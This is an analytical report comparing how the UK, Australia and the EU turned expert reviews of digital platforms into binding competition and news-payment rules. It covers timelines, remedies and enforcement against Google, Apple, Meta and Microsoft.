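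On 30 June 2026 the CMA proposed conduct requirements that would make Apple and Google let app developers steer users to other payment options on fair and reasonable terms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator proposes letting developers steer users off Apple and Google payments* that the firms could still charge a fee, but it would have to be lower than their current commissions. Wolters Kluwer's *The CMA's Steering Fee Framework for Apple and Google* suggests that the CMA chose a formal rule because steering affects a central source of the platforms' revenue. This fits the CMA's earlier statement that it was unlikely to accept commitments from firms with little incentive to change.

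Apple called the proposal "highly intrusive" and a form of price regulation, as iClarified's *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation* (2026) reports. A limit on what Apple can charge for steering does regulate a price, but if the CMA allowed steering without such a limit, Apple could charge as much as its normal commission and leave developers no reason to steer. The platforms want a fair fee to be based on the value they provide, while many developers want it based on cost, if there is a fee at all. The CMA published the responses on 14 August, and the rule was still a proposal in early November.

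A further proposal, from October 2026, would open the iPhone's contactless payment chip to rival digital wallets. KBY Technologies' *iPhone NFC Contactless* reports that Apple would have to offer a second technical route to the chip and that the CMA expects fees "substantially lower" than today's. Apple says the change would weaken privacy and security. The CMA published the responses on 2 December without setting a date for its decision.

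### Two market investigations without orders

The CMA also had its older market investigation powers while the new regime was starting up. It completed two investigations of digital markets in 2025 and ordered no changes in either.

The first was the investigation of mobile browsers and cloud gaming that Apple had challenged in court. It ended in March 2025 with a finding that Apple held back competition by making every browser on the iPhone use Apple's engine, WebKit. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA deal with this through the SMS regime. By November 2026, four years after the investigation opened, the CMA still listed removing the WebKit restriction as future work.

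The second covered cloud computing, in which firms rent storage and processing power from providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. It ended in July 2025 with a recommendation that the CMA consider SMS investigations of both companies. The CMA instead agreed on a voluntary process with them. In *On track*, a September 2026 speech, Hayter, the CMA's executive director for digital markets, said the two firms had made changes that help customers use several cloud providers at once. An SMS investigation of cloud services remains possible.

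Under the new regime, the CMA is examining one issue from the cloud investigation as part of a wider SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software. The issue is Microsoft's software licences, which may discourage customers from running its programs on rival clouds. The CMA proposed to designate Microsoft on 16 October 2026, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the statutory deadline for a final decision. If the CMA meets that deadline and then moves as fast as it did on Google search, the first rule for Microsoft would arrive around October 2027, more than two years after the cloud investigation ended.

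These cases weaken the argument that a market investigation in 2020 would have produced faster rules. The CMA's inquiry groups could issue orders but preferred to pass the problem to a regulator that could revise its rules. But no such regulator existed in 2020, so an inquiry group would have had more reason to issue orders itself.

### The 2020 remedies today

| Remedy proposed in 2020 | Position in early December 2026 |
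|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Three conduct requirements on Google search, none on any other firm |
| Limits on Google's payments for default positions | No rule |
| Choice screens | Revised proposal, decision expected by the end of 2026 |
| Click and query data for rival search engines | No rule |
| Facebook interoperability | No rule, and Meta is not designated |
| Choice over personalised advertising | No rule |
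| Separation of Google's advertising businesses | No rule, and its designations don't cover display advertising tools |
| Fee transparency in advertising | No rule, though the CMA may consider transparency in search advertising |
| Consumer data mobility | In force for Google search only |

The data portability requirement on Google is no substitute for access to its click and query data. To learn which results are useful, a rival search engine needs records of what very large numbers of people searched for and clicked on. Under the portability requirement, it gets these records only from users who choose to send their own history, and few are likely to do so.

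The biggest omission is Meta, Facebook's parent company, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has not investigated for strategic market status, although Facebook was one of the two main subjects of its 2020 study. By June 2026 the CMA had launched four such investigations, into Google, Apple and Microsoft. Its three designations so far cover search and mobile platforms. If the CMA opened an investigation into Meta in December 2026 and kept to its pace on Google search, the first rule for Meta would come in about May 2028, nearly eight years after the study.

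### Did the growth steer slow the regime?

The CMA was under political pressure to support economic growth when it began using its powers. In January 2025, a week after it opened the Google investigation, ministers replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. In May they issued a strategic steer, a statement of priorities for the CMA to take into account. They asked the CMA to use the digital regime "independently, flexibly, proportionately and collaboratively" and to unlock opportunities for growth.

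Critics think the regime has been slow and timid as a result. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, called for a new steer in its 2026 report *Bottleneck Britain*. Macfarlanes don't blame the steer directly, but they say the regime was months behind its own plans by early 2026. The CMA had at first aimed to impose requirements at around the same time as the designations. It had also planned to consult on Apple's steering rules from autumn 2025, but didn't do so until 30 June 2026. Macfarlanes also saw signs of reduced ambition. For example, the fair ranking proposal left out specialised search services, such as flight comparison, even though competition authorities have worried for years about how Google treats them.

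Hayter rejected the charge in the speech. He said that the steer sets policy priorities without undermining the CMA's independence, and that it would be hard to object to a regulator being swift and proportionate. He argued that the CMA was doing "exactly what we said we would do", following the plans it published in 2025. He also defended commitments as a quick way to settle simpler issues early, and said the CMA would be less likely to accept them as the issues became harder. The government said in response to the think tank's report that it backed the CMA to use its tools as robustly as it considered necessary.

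Hayter's claim that the CMA followed its plan is only partly right. The CMA consulted on access to the iPhone's payment chip in autumn 2026, as it had promised in a July letter to a parliamentary committee (CMA, 2026). But it missed its original date for steering, and it acknowledged in its response on the app store commitments that it had changed its initial plan.

It is harder to show that the steer caused the delay. The CMA met its statutory deadlines for designation. The delay came afterwards, when the Act sets no deadline and a cautious regulator can wait longer. The Act would have let the CMA consult on draft requirements in June 2025, alongside Google's proposed designation. Instead, the CMA published a "roadmap" of possible measures, a step it had added to the process in March, two months before the final steer. The CMA was also using a new law for the first time, against firms with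 strong reasons to challenge it, and had to rewrite the choice screen proposal because AI assistants had changed how people search.

Even if the critics are right, the steer had little effect on the overall lag. If the CMA had imposed its first requirement on the day it designated Google, the lag from the Furman review would have been 79 months instead of 87. The steer may have had more influence on which firms and practices the CMA chose to tackle, including its decision to leave Meta alone, but there is little direct evidence of that either.

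## Australia: one inquiry, a fast law on news payments and a slow one on competition

Australia passed a law on payments for news about 19 months after the ACCC published its first report on digital platforms. That law had not bound any platform by March 2025, and a law that compels payment did not take effect until August 2026. The ACCC proposed a full regime of competition rules in November 2022, but no bill had appeared four years later.

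### Three inquiries and 14 reports

The Digital Platforms Inquiry began in December 2017 as a study of how search engines and social media affected news and advertising. Its 23 recommendations reflect that origin, with ten on media, journalism and online content, eight on consumers and privacy, and only five on competition.

Two of those five asked for more inquiries. The ACCC wanted a specialist branch that could study platforms for at least five years, and an 18-month inquiry into ad tech, the systems used to buy, sell and place online adverts. The government ordered both inquiries in February 2020. The ad tech inquiry ended in September 2021 with six recommendations. The longer inquiry, the Digital Platform Services Inquiry, produced ten reports, including the 2022 regulatory reform report, which made four recommendations. According to the ACCC's *March 2025 final report* (2025), the last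 of the ten came out on 23 June 2025. It added two recommendations, for a continuing role in monitoring new technologies and for better coordination among regulators. Across the three inquiries, the ACCC counts 14 reports and 35 recommendations.

The ACCC first recommended an ex ante competition regime in 2022. It had not done so in 2019, although the Furman panel had proposed one four months before the ACCC's first report. The extra years of study gave the ACCC much more detailed evidence on app stores, advertising and search, but they also meant that ministers had no proposal for platform-wide competition rules until more than three years after that report.

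### How the news code produced deals

The proposal on news was ready much sooner. The ACCC thought that publishers depended on Google and Facebook for readers and so had little power to bargain with them. Its remedy, which Australian Competition Law's *Digital Platforms Inquiry* reproduces in full, was a set of codes written by the platforms themselves. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, would designate the platforms, and each would have nine months to write a code for its dealings with news businesses. A code would have to include four commitments:

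- share data with news businesses;
- warn them early of changes to how the platform ranks or displays news;
- not stand in the way of their earning money from their content;
- negotiate fairly over revenue when the platform gains from their content.

ACMA could approve a code, ask for changes and punish breaches. If a platform failed to submit an acceptable code in time, ACMA would write a mandatory standard instead.

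The government supported this only in principle in December 2019. On 20 April 2020, with the pandemic cutting into publishers' advertising income, it dropped the idea of letting platforms write the rules and asked the ACCC to draft a mandatory code. The News Media Bargaining Code took effect on 3 March 2021. It allowed the Treasurer to designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with registered news businesses. If the two sides couldn't agree on a price, each would submit a final offer and an arbitration panel would choose one. This is risky for a platform, because a panel that finds its offer too low must accept the publisher's offer unless that is plainly against the public interest.

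Facebook responded to the bill in February 2021 by blocking news in Australia for about a week. It restored news after the government agreed to several changes. The Treasurer would have to give a platform at least a month's notice before designating it, and first consider whether it had already contributed significantly to Australian journalism through commercial deals. A platform could therefore avoid arbitration by signing enough deals in advance.

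Google and Facebook made deals with news publishers. The code is thought to have led to about 36 agreements, one of which covered 24 smaller publishers (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). In a December 2022 review, the Treasury judged the code a success so far but recommended five improvements. While the deals lasted, the Treasurer had little reason to designate any platform under the code.

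But the deals were voluntary and ran for a limited time. Meta, Facebook's parent, chose not to renew its deals (McNamara 2026, *Amended NBI finally goes before Parliament*), a decision it announced in March 2024. The government could then have designated Meta, but the code applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta could have avoided paying by removing news from Facebook and Instagram. Publishers would have lost the traffic as well as the money. The threat was credible because Facebook had already blocked news in Australia once, and Meta had been blocking it in Canada since August 2023. According to the ACCC, no platform had been designated by March 2025.

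### The News Bargaining Incentive

On 12 December 2024 the Australian Government announced a second mechanism, the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on large platforms that they can reduce by paying Australian news businesses. The government says it fixes the loophole that let platforms avoid the first mechanism by withdrawing news, because they owe the charge whether or not they carry news.

According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a corporate group is liable to pay if it runs either a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search service with more than 10 million, and earns more than A$250 million a year from Australian advertising on such services. UTS names Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn as the platforms that will have to choose between paying and making deals.

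The charge is 2.75% of that advertising revenue. CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a critique by a US technology lobby group, reports that the bill introduced by the government on 13 August 2026 set the rate at 2.5%, and that ministers raised it by amendment on 20 August, the day of the final vote. KPMG and the law firm JWS's summary, *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026), also give the enacted rate as 2.75%. MLex (2026) gave the original 2.5% on the day the law passed, and other reports repeated that figure.

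A platform can reduce its charge by making deals with news businesses. Payments to small and medium businesses count at 200% of their value, and payments to larger ones at 150%. A group with A$1 billion in relevant advertising revenue would owe A$27.5 million, but it could cancel the whole charge by paying larger publishers about A$18.3 million or smaller ones about A$13.8 million. Deals would therefore cost it a third to a half less than the charge. The saving is probably larger after tax, because payments for content are normally deductible for company income tax, while the Australian Taxation Office says the charge is not.

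Two conditions keep a platform from giving all the money to a few news groups. The platform must make deals with at least eight separate groups to claim any reduction, and deals with one group can cancel at most a quarter of the charge. In the example, the limit for one group is about A$6.9 million, which a payment of A$4.6 million to a large publisher would reach. The platform can carry any excess forward to later years.

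If platforms pay the charge instead, the government passes the money on to news businesses. Ten per cent goes to grants, half of it for the national newswire, Australian Associated Press, and half for very small publishers. Each business's share of the rest depends mainly on how many journalists and editors it employs, with extra weight for small, regional and diverse outlets.

The design changed a good deal in the four months before it became law:

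| Feature | Draft of April 2026 | Law of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.75% |
| Revenue it applies to | All Australian revenue | Australian digital advertising revenue |
| News groups needed for a reduction | Four | Eight |
| Professional networks such as LinkedIn | Exempt | Covered above the thresholds |

The narrower base was a concession to the platforms, though perhaps a small one for companies that earn most of their Australian income from adverts. Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino said in an interview (Treasury Ministers, 2026) that the first rate increase, to 2.5%, was meant to keep the total about the same. The changes to the number of deals favoured smaller publishers. UTS had called the draft "deeply flawed" because a platform could have sent all its money to four recipients.

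CCIA rightly objects that the charge has no real connection to whether a platform benefits from news. That is hard to reconcile with Mulino's argument in the same interview that technology companies should compensate news producers "if they're using news". But a charge that applied only to platforms that carry news would have the same loophole as the 2021 code. The measure makes more sense as a tax that funds journalism than as a price for content.

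According to JWS, the law's definition of a search service also excludes services that rely solely or mainly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A search engine that only uses such a model to summarise or interpret results still counts. The law therefore covers Google's AI Overviews but not a stand-alone assistant that answers questions from its own training, even if it sells adverts.

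### Nineteen months or 85

The News Media Bargaining Code took effect just over 19 months after the ACCC's July 2019 report, which is very fast for a rule that came from a digital market inquiry. The News Bargaining Incentive commenced on 27 August 2026, 85 months after the report.

The strict definition of a binding rule gives the later date. Under the 2021 law, a platform had to bargain only after the Treasurer designated it, and the Treasurer had designated none by March 2025. The 2026 law makes any group above the thresholds liable without designation. It applies from the 2025–26 financial year, which ended before Parliament voted, and the first returns are due by the end of December 2026.

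The longer figure understates the code's effect. Publishers received money from 2021 onwards, probably much more than they would have without the threat of arbitration. The UK's commitments from Apple and Google similarly rely on the possibility of a rule to keep the firms to their promises. But Meta's exit from its deals is a good reason not to count such arrangements as binding. Meta stopped paying when it no longer feared the consequences, and publishers had no legal remedy.

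The 2026 law looks close enough to the ACCC's original proposal to count as a binding version of it, because it covers payment for content, the part publishers cared about most. But the ACCC also wanted platforms to share data and give notice of ranking changes, and the law deals only with payment. One could therefore argue that even 85 months is too short, and that the original proposal is still a censored case more than 88 months after the report.

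### A competition regime without a bill

The competition proposals have taken longer and produced less. One of the simplest was the ACCC's 2019 request that Google give Australian Android users the same choice of default search engine and browser that it was introducing in Europe. If Google didn't do this within six months, the ACCC would ask the government to consider compelling it. Ministers only noted the proposal and told the ACCC to monitor how the European version worked.

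The ACCC reported in September 2021 that the European choice screen had done little so far to change the supply of search services, partly because of its design and partly because the pandemic had held back sales of new Android devices. It still thought a better-designed screen could help, and it asked for the power to require one. It repeated the recommendation in 2022 and 2024, but Australia has no such rule.

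The ad tech report of September 2021 made six further recommendations. Two were for Google to disclose more about its use of data and its auctions, and one was for the industry to set standards on fees and verification. The other three would have given the ACCC powers to write rules on conflicts of interest, data advantages and transparency.

A year later, the regulatory reform report included these powers in its wider proposal for codes covering designated platforms. Legislation would set out the principles behind the codes, which would address conduct such as self-preferencing, tying products together, making it hard to switch, and denying rivals access to data or essential device features.

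| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2021 | Ad tech report | – |
| 11 November 2022 | Regulatory reform report published | 13.5 |
| 8 December 2023 | Government supports the regime in principle | 12.9 |
| 2 December 2024 | Government publishes proposal paper | 11.8 |
| 14 February 2025 | Consultation closes | 2.4 |
| 23 June 2025 | ACCC's last report published | 4.3 |

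The proposal paper kept the main idea, under which an act of Parliament would set broad obligations for designated platforms and secondary legislation would add detailed ones for each service. App stores and ad tech would come first, and the government sought views on whether social media should also have priority. The ACCC welcomed the proposal in its final report and called for timely legislation.

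In September 2026, *Explaining ACCC* (Rijo, 2026) said the six ad tech recommendations had still not been legislated, and no bill for the wider competition regime seems to have appeared since. By early December 2026, almost 22 months had passed since the consultation closed and almost 49 since the regulatory reform report.

Parliament is not the obstacle, since it passed the News Bargaining Incentive a week after the government introduced it. The electoral calendar does not explain much either. The government that published the proposal paper won re-election in May 2025 with a larger majority and could have introduced a bill at any time since.

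American trade pressure may have made the Australian government more cautious. On 21 February 2025, a week after the consultation closed, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations that burden American companies. A regime that started with app stores and ad tech would mainly affect Apple and Google, making it an obvious target for retaliation.

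The same pressure did not stop the news law. CCIA argues that this law breaches the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States, which forbids either country from making an advantage, such as a lower tax, conditional on the use of domestic content. It wants Australia to repeal the charge and the US government to prepare a trade response. The complaint about domestic content has some merit, because only deals with Australian news businesses reduce the charge. Ministers knew of these objections, which CCIA had made repeatedly during the drafting, but they went ahead with the law and raised the rate on the last day.

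So trade pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Ministers may have preferred one dispute with Washington to two, but there is little direct evidence for that. Domestic politics probably also mattered. News publishers are few, well organised and important to politicians, and they stood to receive money from the news payments law. The benefits of cheaper apps or more open advertising markets would be spread over millions of consumers and businesses, most of whom have never heard of the competition proposal.

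### What became of the 23 recommendations

The ACCC's last report includes an appendix on what happened to every recommendation since 2019. The table below starts from that March 2025 account and adds the 2026 news law and the merger rules that began in January 2026. A recommendation counts as "binding" if at least part of it is now an enforceable rule that applies to platforms, even if the rule also applies to everyone else.

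| No. | Recommendation | Response in 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New factors for judging mergers | Noted | Binding, in altered form |
| 2 | Advance notice of platforms' acquisitions | Supported | Binding |
| 3 | Choice of search engine and browser | Noted | Pending |
| 4 | Specialist branch and long inquiry | Supported | Further study |
| 5 | Ad tech inquiry | Supported | Further study |
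| 6 | One regulatory framework for all media | Supported | Pending |
| 7 | Codes for dealings with news businesses | Supported in principle | Binding, in altered form |
| 8 | Copyright take-down code | Rejected | Rejected |
| 9 | Stable funding for public broadcasters | Supported | Funding |
| 10 | Grants for local journalism | Supported in principle | Funding |
| 11 | Tax relief for gifts to journalism | Rejected | Rejected |
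| 12 | Digital literacy in the community | Supported in principle | Funding |
| 13 | Digital media literacy in schools | Supported in principle | Funding |
| 14 | Monitoring of credibility labels on news | Supported in principle | Voluntary action |
| 15 | Enforceable code on disinformation | Supported in principle | Abandoned |
| 16 | Stronger Privacy Act protections | Mixed | Binding in part |
| 17 | Broader privacy reform | Supported | Pending |
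| 18 | Privacy code for platforms | Supported in principle | Pending |
| 19 | Right to sue for serious invasions of privacy | Noted | Binding |
| 20 | Ban on unfair contract terms | Noted | Binding |
| 21 | Ban on unfair trading practices | Noted | Pending |
| 22 | Standards for handling complaints | Supported in principle | Pending |
| 23 | Ombuds scheme for disputes | Supported in principle | Pending |

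Six of the 23 recommendations led to binding rules. Seven led only to funding, further study or voluntary action, seven are pending, and the government abandoned one and rejected two from the start. The count of six is generous because it includes three doubtful cases. The ACCC's description of the merger law mentions neither of the two factors it had asked for in its first recommendation, the news law covers only payment, and Parliament has carried out only part of the sixteenth recommendation, on privacy. Excluding these cases leaves three. In March 2025, the ACCC marked five recommendations as implemented, but three of those concerned inquiries or broadcasters' funding.

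The government's first response was a poor guide to which recommendations would become binding. Three of the five recommendations that ministers only noted in 2019 are now binding in some form, compared with only one of the nine they supported in principle, the one on news. The numbers are small, and a change of government explains part of the pattern, since Labor took office in May 2022 and passed all three of the laws that its predecessor had left open. Still, the pattern suggests that the "support in principle" the competition regime received in 2023 is weak evidence that it will become binding.

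#### Mergers

The ACCC had asked the largest platforms to agree to tell it about planned acquisitions. Parliament went further with a law that received Royal Assent in December 2024. Since 1 January 2026, companies in any industry have had to notify the ACCC of acquisitions above certain thresholds and wait for its decision. One of the announced tests covers deals worth at least A$250 million worldwide when the companies together have at least A$200 million in Australian turnover and the target has a material connection to the country. Counting the value of the deal matters in digital markets because a start-up can be valuable long before it has any revenue. Instagram had none when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, so a test based only on the target's turnover would have missed it.

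The merger rules came 77 months after the 2019 report. They don't single out platforms, but the ACCC expects the largest platforms to meet some or all of the thresholds because of their size.

#### Privacy

The recommendations on privacy led first to another review, which began in October 2020 and reported in February 2023. The government responded that September. A first set of reforms became law in December 2024. They included a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy but left out most of the ACCC's wider agenda, such as stronger consent rules and a right to have personal data erased.

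One piece came earlier, when the maximum penalties for serious or repeated privacy breaches rose on 13 December 2022, about 41 months after the ACCC's report. This is the inquiry's first enforceable change on the loose count, which includes any recommended rule in force. But the government introduced the bill within weeks of hackers stealing the personal data of millions of Australians from the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Those thefts are probably why it acted urgently on an idea the ACCC had put forward three years before.

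The privacy regulator must also register a narrower version of the platform privacy code, the Children's Online Privacy Code, by 10 December 2026, according to JWS. It will cover social media and other online services that children are likely to use. The ACCC had wanted a code to protect users of all ages.

#### Disinformation

The ACCC proposed a code, enforced by a regulator, for handling complaints about disinformation that could cause serious public harm. Platforms published a voluntary code in February 2021, which had nine signatories by 2025, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and TikTok. A bill to give ACMA stronger powers reached Parliament on 12 September 2024. It attracted intense public debate and lacked support in the Senate, and the government abandoned it on 24 November. ACMA still monitors the voluntary code but can't punish a platform that breaks it.

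#### Unfair practices and complaints

Rules on unfair contracts were easier to pass because Australia already had some. Courts could strike out an unfair term in a standard contract, but a company faced no penalty for including it. Since 9 November 2023, it can be fined A$50 million or more. The ACCC also recommended stronger rules of this kind in its 2022 report, but the law received assent two days before the report became public, so the report doesn't deserve credit for it.

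A general ban on unfair trading practices would cover conduct that existing consumer law misses, such as hiding the button to cancel a subscription. The government consulted on a ban in late 2024, and in March 2025 it promised a further consultation on protecting small businesses. In an ACCC survey from late 2024, 72% of people who had used a large online marketplace in the past year reported at least one potentially unfair practice. That figure includes fairly minor annoyances such as the most common one, a marketing email about something they had looked at but not bought, which 42% reported. Hidden fees affected 21% and accidental subscriptions 10%.

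Progress on complaints has been worse. The government asked the industry to write voluntary standards for handling disputes by July 2024, but the industry had published none by 20 March 2025. The exception is scams, where a law of February 2025 requires designated businesses to take reasonable steps against them, with penalties for failure and an outside body to hear victims' complaints. The law came 27 months after the ACCC's regulatory reform report recommended such duties. Like the news code, it applies to a platform only after a minister designates its sector. The government has said social media, paid search advertising and messaging will be among the first sectors designated.

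### The court case that overtook the regime

Australia's first major competition rule for a platform will probably come from a private lawsuit. Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in the Federal Court in November 2020, after Apple removed the game from its app store for offering Epic's own payment system. Epic relied on Australia's existing ban on misusing market power, and the court found in August 2025 that Apple had broken it.

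A second judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Epic Games Inc v Apple Inc (No 2)* (2026), settled the remedy on 22 October 2026. Over 1,104 paragraphs, Justice Beach considered how far an Australian court could go in changing a global company's business, including whether an order could restrict otherwise lawful conduct to undo the effects of the illegal conduct, and whether it could reach beyond Australia.

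Apple must allow rival ways to distribute apps on its devices in Australia, and other in-app payment systems. Most of the changes take effect on 1 March 2027, though Apple can seek an extension to 3 May, according to Telecompaper's *Apple ordered to open iOS to rival app stores in Australia*. A successful appeal could overturn or delay them.

The case took about 71 months from filing to the order and will have taken 75 by the time Apple has to comply. This supports the ACCC's argument that litigation is too slow for digital markets. But the court reached an enforceable result before the government had introduced a bill, and that result is more demanding than anything the UK's CMA has imposed on Apple. The CMA has so far only proposed to let developers steer users to other ways to pay.

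A lawsuit covers less than the regime the ACCC wants. The order binds only Apple, and Epic had to bring a separate case against Google over its app store. Epic also had the money and determination to litigate for six years, which few app developers could match. Its case does not address ad tech or default search engines, where the ACCC's proposals have yet to become law.

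## The European Union and Germany: two routes from expert report to law

The EU's special advisers published their report three weeks after the Furman review, and 59 months later the EU had conduct rules in force for six large platforms. Germany passed a law 16 months after its own expert commission reported, but its competition authority took much longer to bind anyone under it. In some ways, each law resembles the other jurisdiction's expert report more than its own.

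### What the EU advisers recommended

The economist Jacques Crémer, the competition lawyer Heike Schweitzer and the data scientist Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye thought that the two main EU competition rules, which forbid restrictive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position, were flexible enough for digital markets. They did not propose a list of banned practices, and they considered utility-style regulation too risky while those markets were changing so quickly.

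The advisers wanted the European Commission to apply the rule on abuse of dominance more strictly. They argued that when a firm is dominant and network effects are strong, allowing harmful conduct tends to do more harm than banning harmless conduct, because competition may not recover. An authority should therefore, in their view, forbid conduct that shields a dominant platform from competition unless the platform can show a clear benefit to consumers, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely.

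For example, the advisers wanted a dominant platform that sets the rules for the businesses trading on it to prove that favouring its own products would not shut out rivals in the long run. They did not consider this practice, known as self-preferencing, always unlawful. For some purchases of start-ups, Skadden explain, the merging companies would similarly have to prove that the deal was harmless or that its benefits made up for the harm. The advisers also wanted stricter data portability duties for dominant platforms.

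Even with this change, the Commission would have had to bring a separate case against each firm for each practice. Its Google Shopping case, about Google placing its own price comparison service above those of rivals, took 79 months from the formal opening to the decision in June 2017. A different burden of proof might have shortened the argument about effects, but other platforms still would not have known in advance what they had to do.

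### How a list of obligations replaced case-by-case enforcement

Much of the pressure for ex ante rules came from elsewhere. The German commission recommended an EU regulation for dominant platforms in September 2019. A few weeks later the European consumer organisation BEUC, in *A European competition policy that serves consumers in the digital era* (2019), called on the incoming Commission to propose ex ante rules "where appropriate". In February 2020 Ursula von der Leyen's new Commission announced it would explore such rules for "gatekeepers", its name for platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers.

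In June 2020 the European Commission consulted on ex ante rules for gatekeepers and on a "new competition tool". The tool resembled the UK's market investigation and would have let the Commission order remedies without finding that any firm had broken the law. Some members of the German commission had asked for much the same thing, according to Schallbruch and colleagues, and Schweitzer wrote one of the European Commission's background studies on how the tool might work.

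The Commission dropped the tool as a separate proposal before the end of the year. Lawyers doubted that the EU treaties gave the tool a secure legal basis, and businesses objected to giving the Commission power over firms that had done nothing wrong. The Commission kept a much narrower version in its proposal for gatekeepers. This version lets it investigate whether to designate a firm, whether a gatekeeper keeps breaking the rules, and whether the rules need to cover new services or practices. The EU therefore has no general equivalent of the power that the CMA declined to use against Google and Facebook in 2020.

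The Commission's impact assessment, its formal comparison of policy options, then considered how flexible the gatekeeper rules should be:

- a fixed list of obligations for firms above numerical thresholds, with little room for judgement;
- a fixed list that the Commission could specify further for each firm and update later, with some discretion over designation;
- a fully flexible regime in which the Commission would decide case by case whom to designate.

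The EU chose the second option, which became the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The UK chose something closer to the third and writes separate requirements for each firm.

| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2019 | Special advisers' report | – |
| 2 June 2020 | Consultations begin | 13.9 |
| 15 December 2020 | Commission proposes the DMA | 6.4 |
| 24 March 2022 | Political agreement | 15.3 |
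| 18 July 2022 | Council gives final approval | 3.8 |
| 1 November 2022 | DMA enters into force | 3.5 |
| 2 May 2023 | DMA begins to apply | 6.0 |
| 6 September 2023 | Commission designates six gatekeepers | 4.1 |
| 7 March 2024 | Conduct obligations apply | 6.0 |
| 23 April 2025 | First fines | 13.5 |

Enactment came 39 months after the advisers' report, the first conduct obligations after 59 months and the first enforcement decision after 73 months. A lesser duty to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions applied from the day of designation, 53 months after the report. In March 2025 the Commission also issued detailed instructions on how Apple must open iPhone features to other companies' devices, but it didn't find a breach in those decisions.

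The EU reached its first conduct obligations about 28 months faster than the UK did after the Furman review. It gained about 23 of those months before enactment. The stages after enactment took 20 months in the EU and 24 in the UK, so writing the duties into the statute saved only a few months. The EU's bigger advantage was coverage. A full set of obligations began to apply on a single day in March 2024 to 22 services run by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft. The CMA imposed its first requirement more than two years later, and it applied to one service of one firm.

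### A quick passage through Parliament and Council

EU laws of this kind need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. They took 19 months to move this one from proposal to final approval, compared with 51 months for the EU's data protection law and 37 for the EU AI Act.

The DMA had a broad majority from the start. Parliament adopted its position in December 2021 by 642 votes to 8. Most of the likely gatekeepers were American, so few governments had a national champion to protect, although Booking.com, which the Commission designated in 2024, is Dutch. The legal basis allowed governments to decide by qualified majority, so one or two of them could not block the law. Germany's new law also made delay less attractive, because companies might face different platform rules in each country. France, which held the Council presidency from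 January 2022, wanted a deal before its presidential election that April.

Agreement also came easily because the Commission drew many of the obligations from competition cases. The ban on self-preferencing in rankings reflects the Google Shopping case. The limits on combining personal data follow a German case against Facebook, and the ban on using sellers' data to compete with them reflects an investigation of Amazon. Legislators could argue about the details of each rule without first settling whether the conduct existed.

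They mostly made the proposal stronger:

| Feature | Commission's proposal, 2020 | Final DMA, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| EU turnover needed for presumed gatekeeper status | €6.5 billion | €7.5 billion |
| Market value that can be used instead | €65 billion | €75 billion |
| Categories of service | Eight | Ten, adding web browsers and virtual assistants |
| Messaging | No duty to connect with rivals | Large services must connect with rivals that ask |
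| Choice screens | None | For search engines, browsers and virtual assistants |
| Fair terms of access for businesses | App stores | App stores, search engines and social networks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide turnover | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches |
| Acquisitions | Duty to report them | Also a possible temporary ban after systematic breaches |

The thresholds also require at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Parliament wanted even higher financial thresholds, €8 billion and €80 billion, to concentrate on the largest firms. It also wanted social networks to connect with one another, as the CMA had suggested for Facebook, but under the final law the Commission only has to consider this in a later review. The Council secured a role for national authorities in investigating possible breaches, though only the Commission can decide that a gatekeeper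 has broken the rules.

The DMA includes several remedies that the CMA proposed in 2020 and that still don't bind anyone in the UK. Google must show choice screens in the EU and give rival search engines access to click and query data on fair terms. Both expert reports would have let a platform justify its conduct, but the DMA gives gatekeepers no general defence of that kind. This speeds up enforcement but means that the Commission can forbid conduct that would have benefited consumers.

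### Enforcement and the 2026 review

The first fines, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple had restricted app developers from directing users to cheaper offers outside its app store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and letting it combine their data for personalised adverts. Both fines were small for companies of this size. Apple's was about 0.15% of its annual turnover, against a maximum of 10%.

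Under the DMA, the Commission should try to finish such cases within 12 months, and these two took 13. The cases against Google began on the same day in March 2024 and took 28 months. The Commission fined Google €890 million on 23 July 2026 for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers on its Play Store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The total combines two fines, according to TechSpot's *The EU just fined Google $1 billion for favoring its own services* (2026). Twenty-eight months is far better than the 79 that Google Shopping took, but it's disappointing that the Commission had to fine Google again for self-preferencing in search nine years after the first decision.

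The Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April 2026. It found the law "fit for purpose", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, and judged it too early for amendments. The Commission has an interest in that conclusion because it enforces the DMA, but it also acknowledged problems, including delays in compliance, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review*.

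*What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that many respondents wanted the obligations extended to AI and cloud computing. For AI, the Commission chose to rely on existing rules. It can act on AI features inside a designated service, such as generated answers in Google search, and on assistants that qualify as virtual assistants under the DMA. It has also consulted on how Google should open Android to rival AI services. But a chatbot that fits none of the DMA's ten service categories isn't covered. The Commission can't add a category itself, so the EU would have to pass another law.

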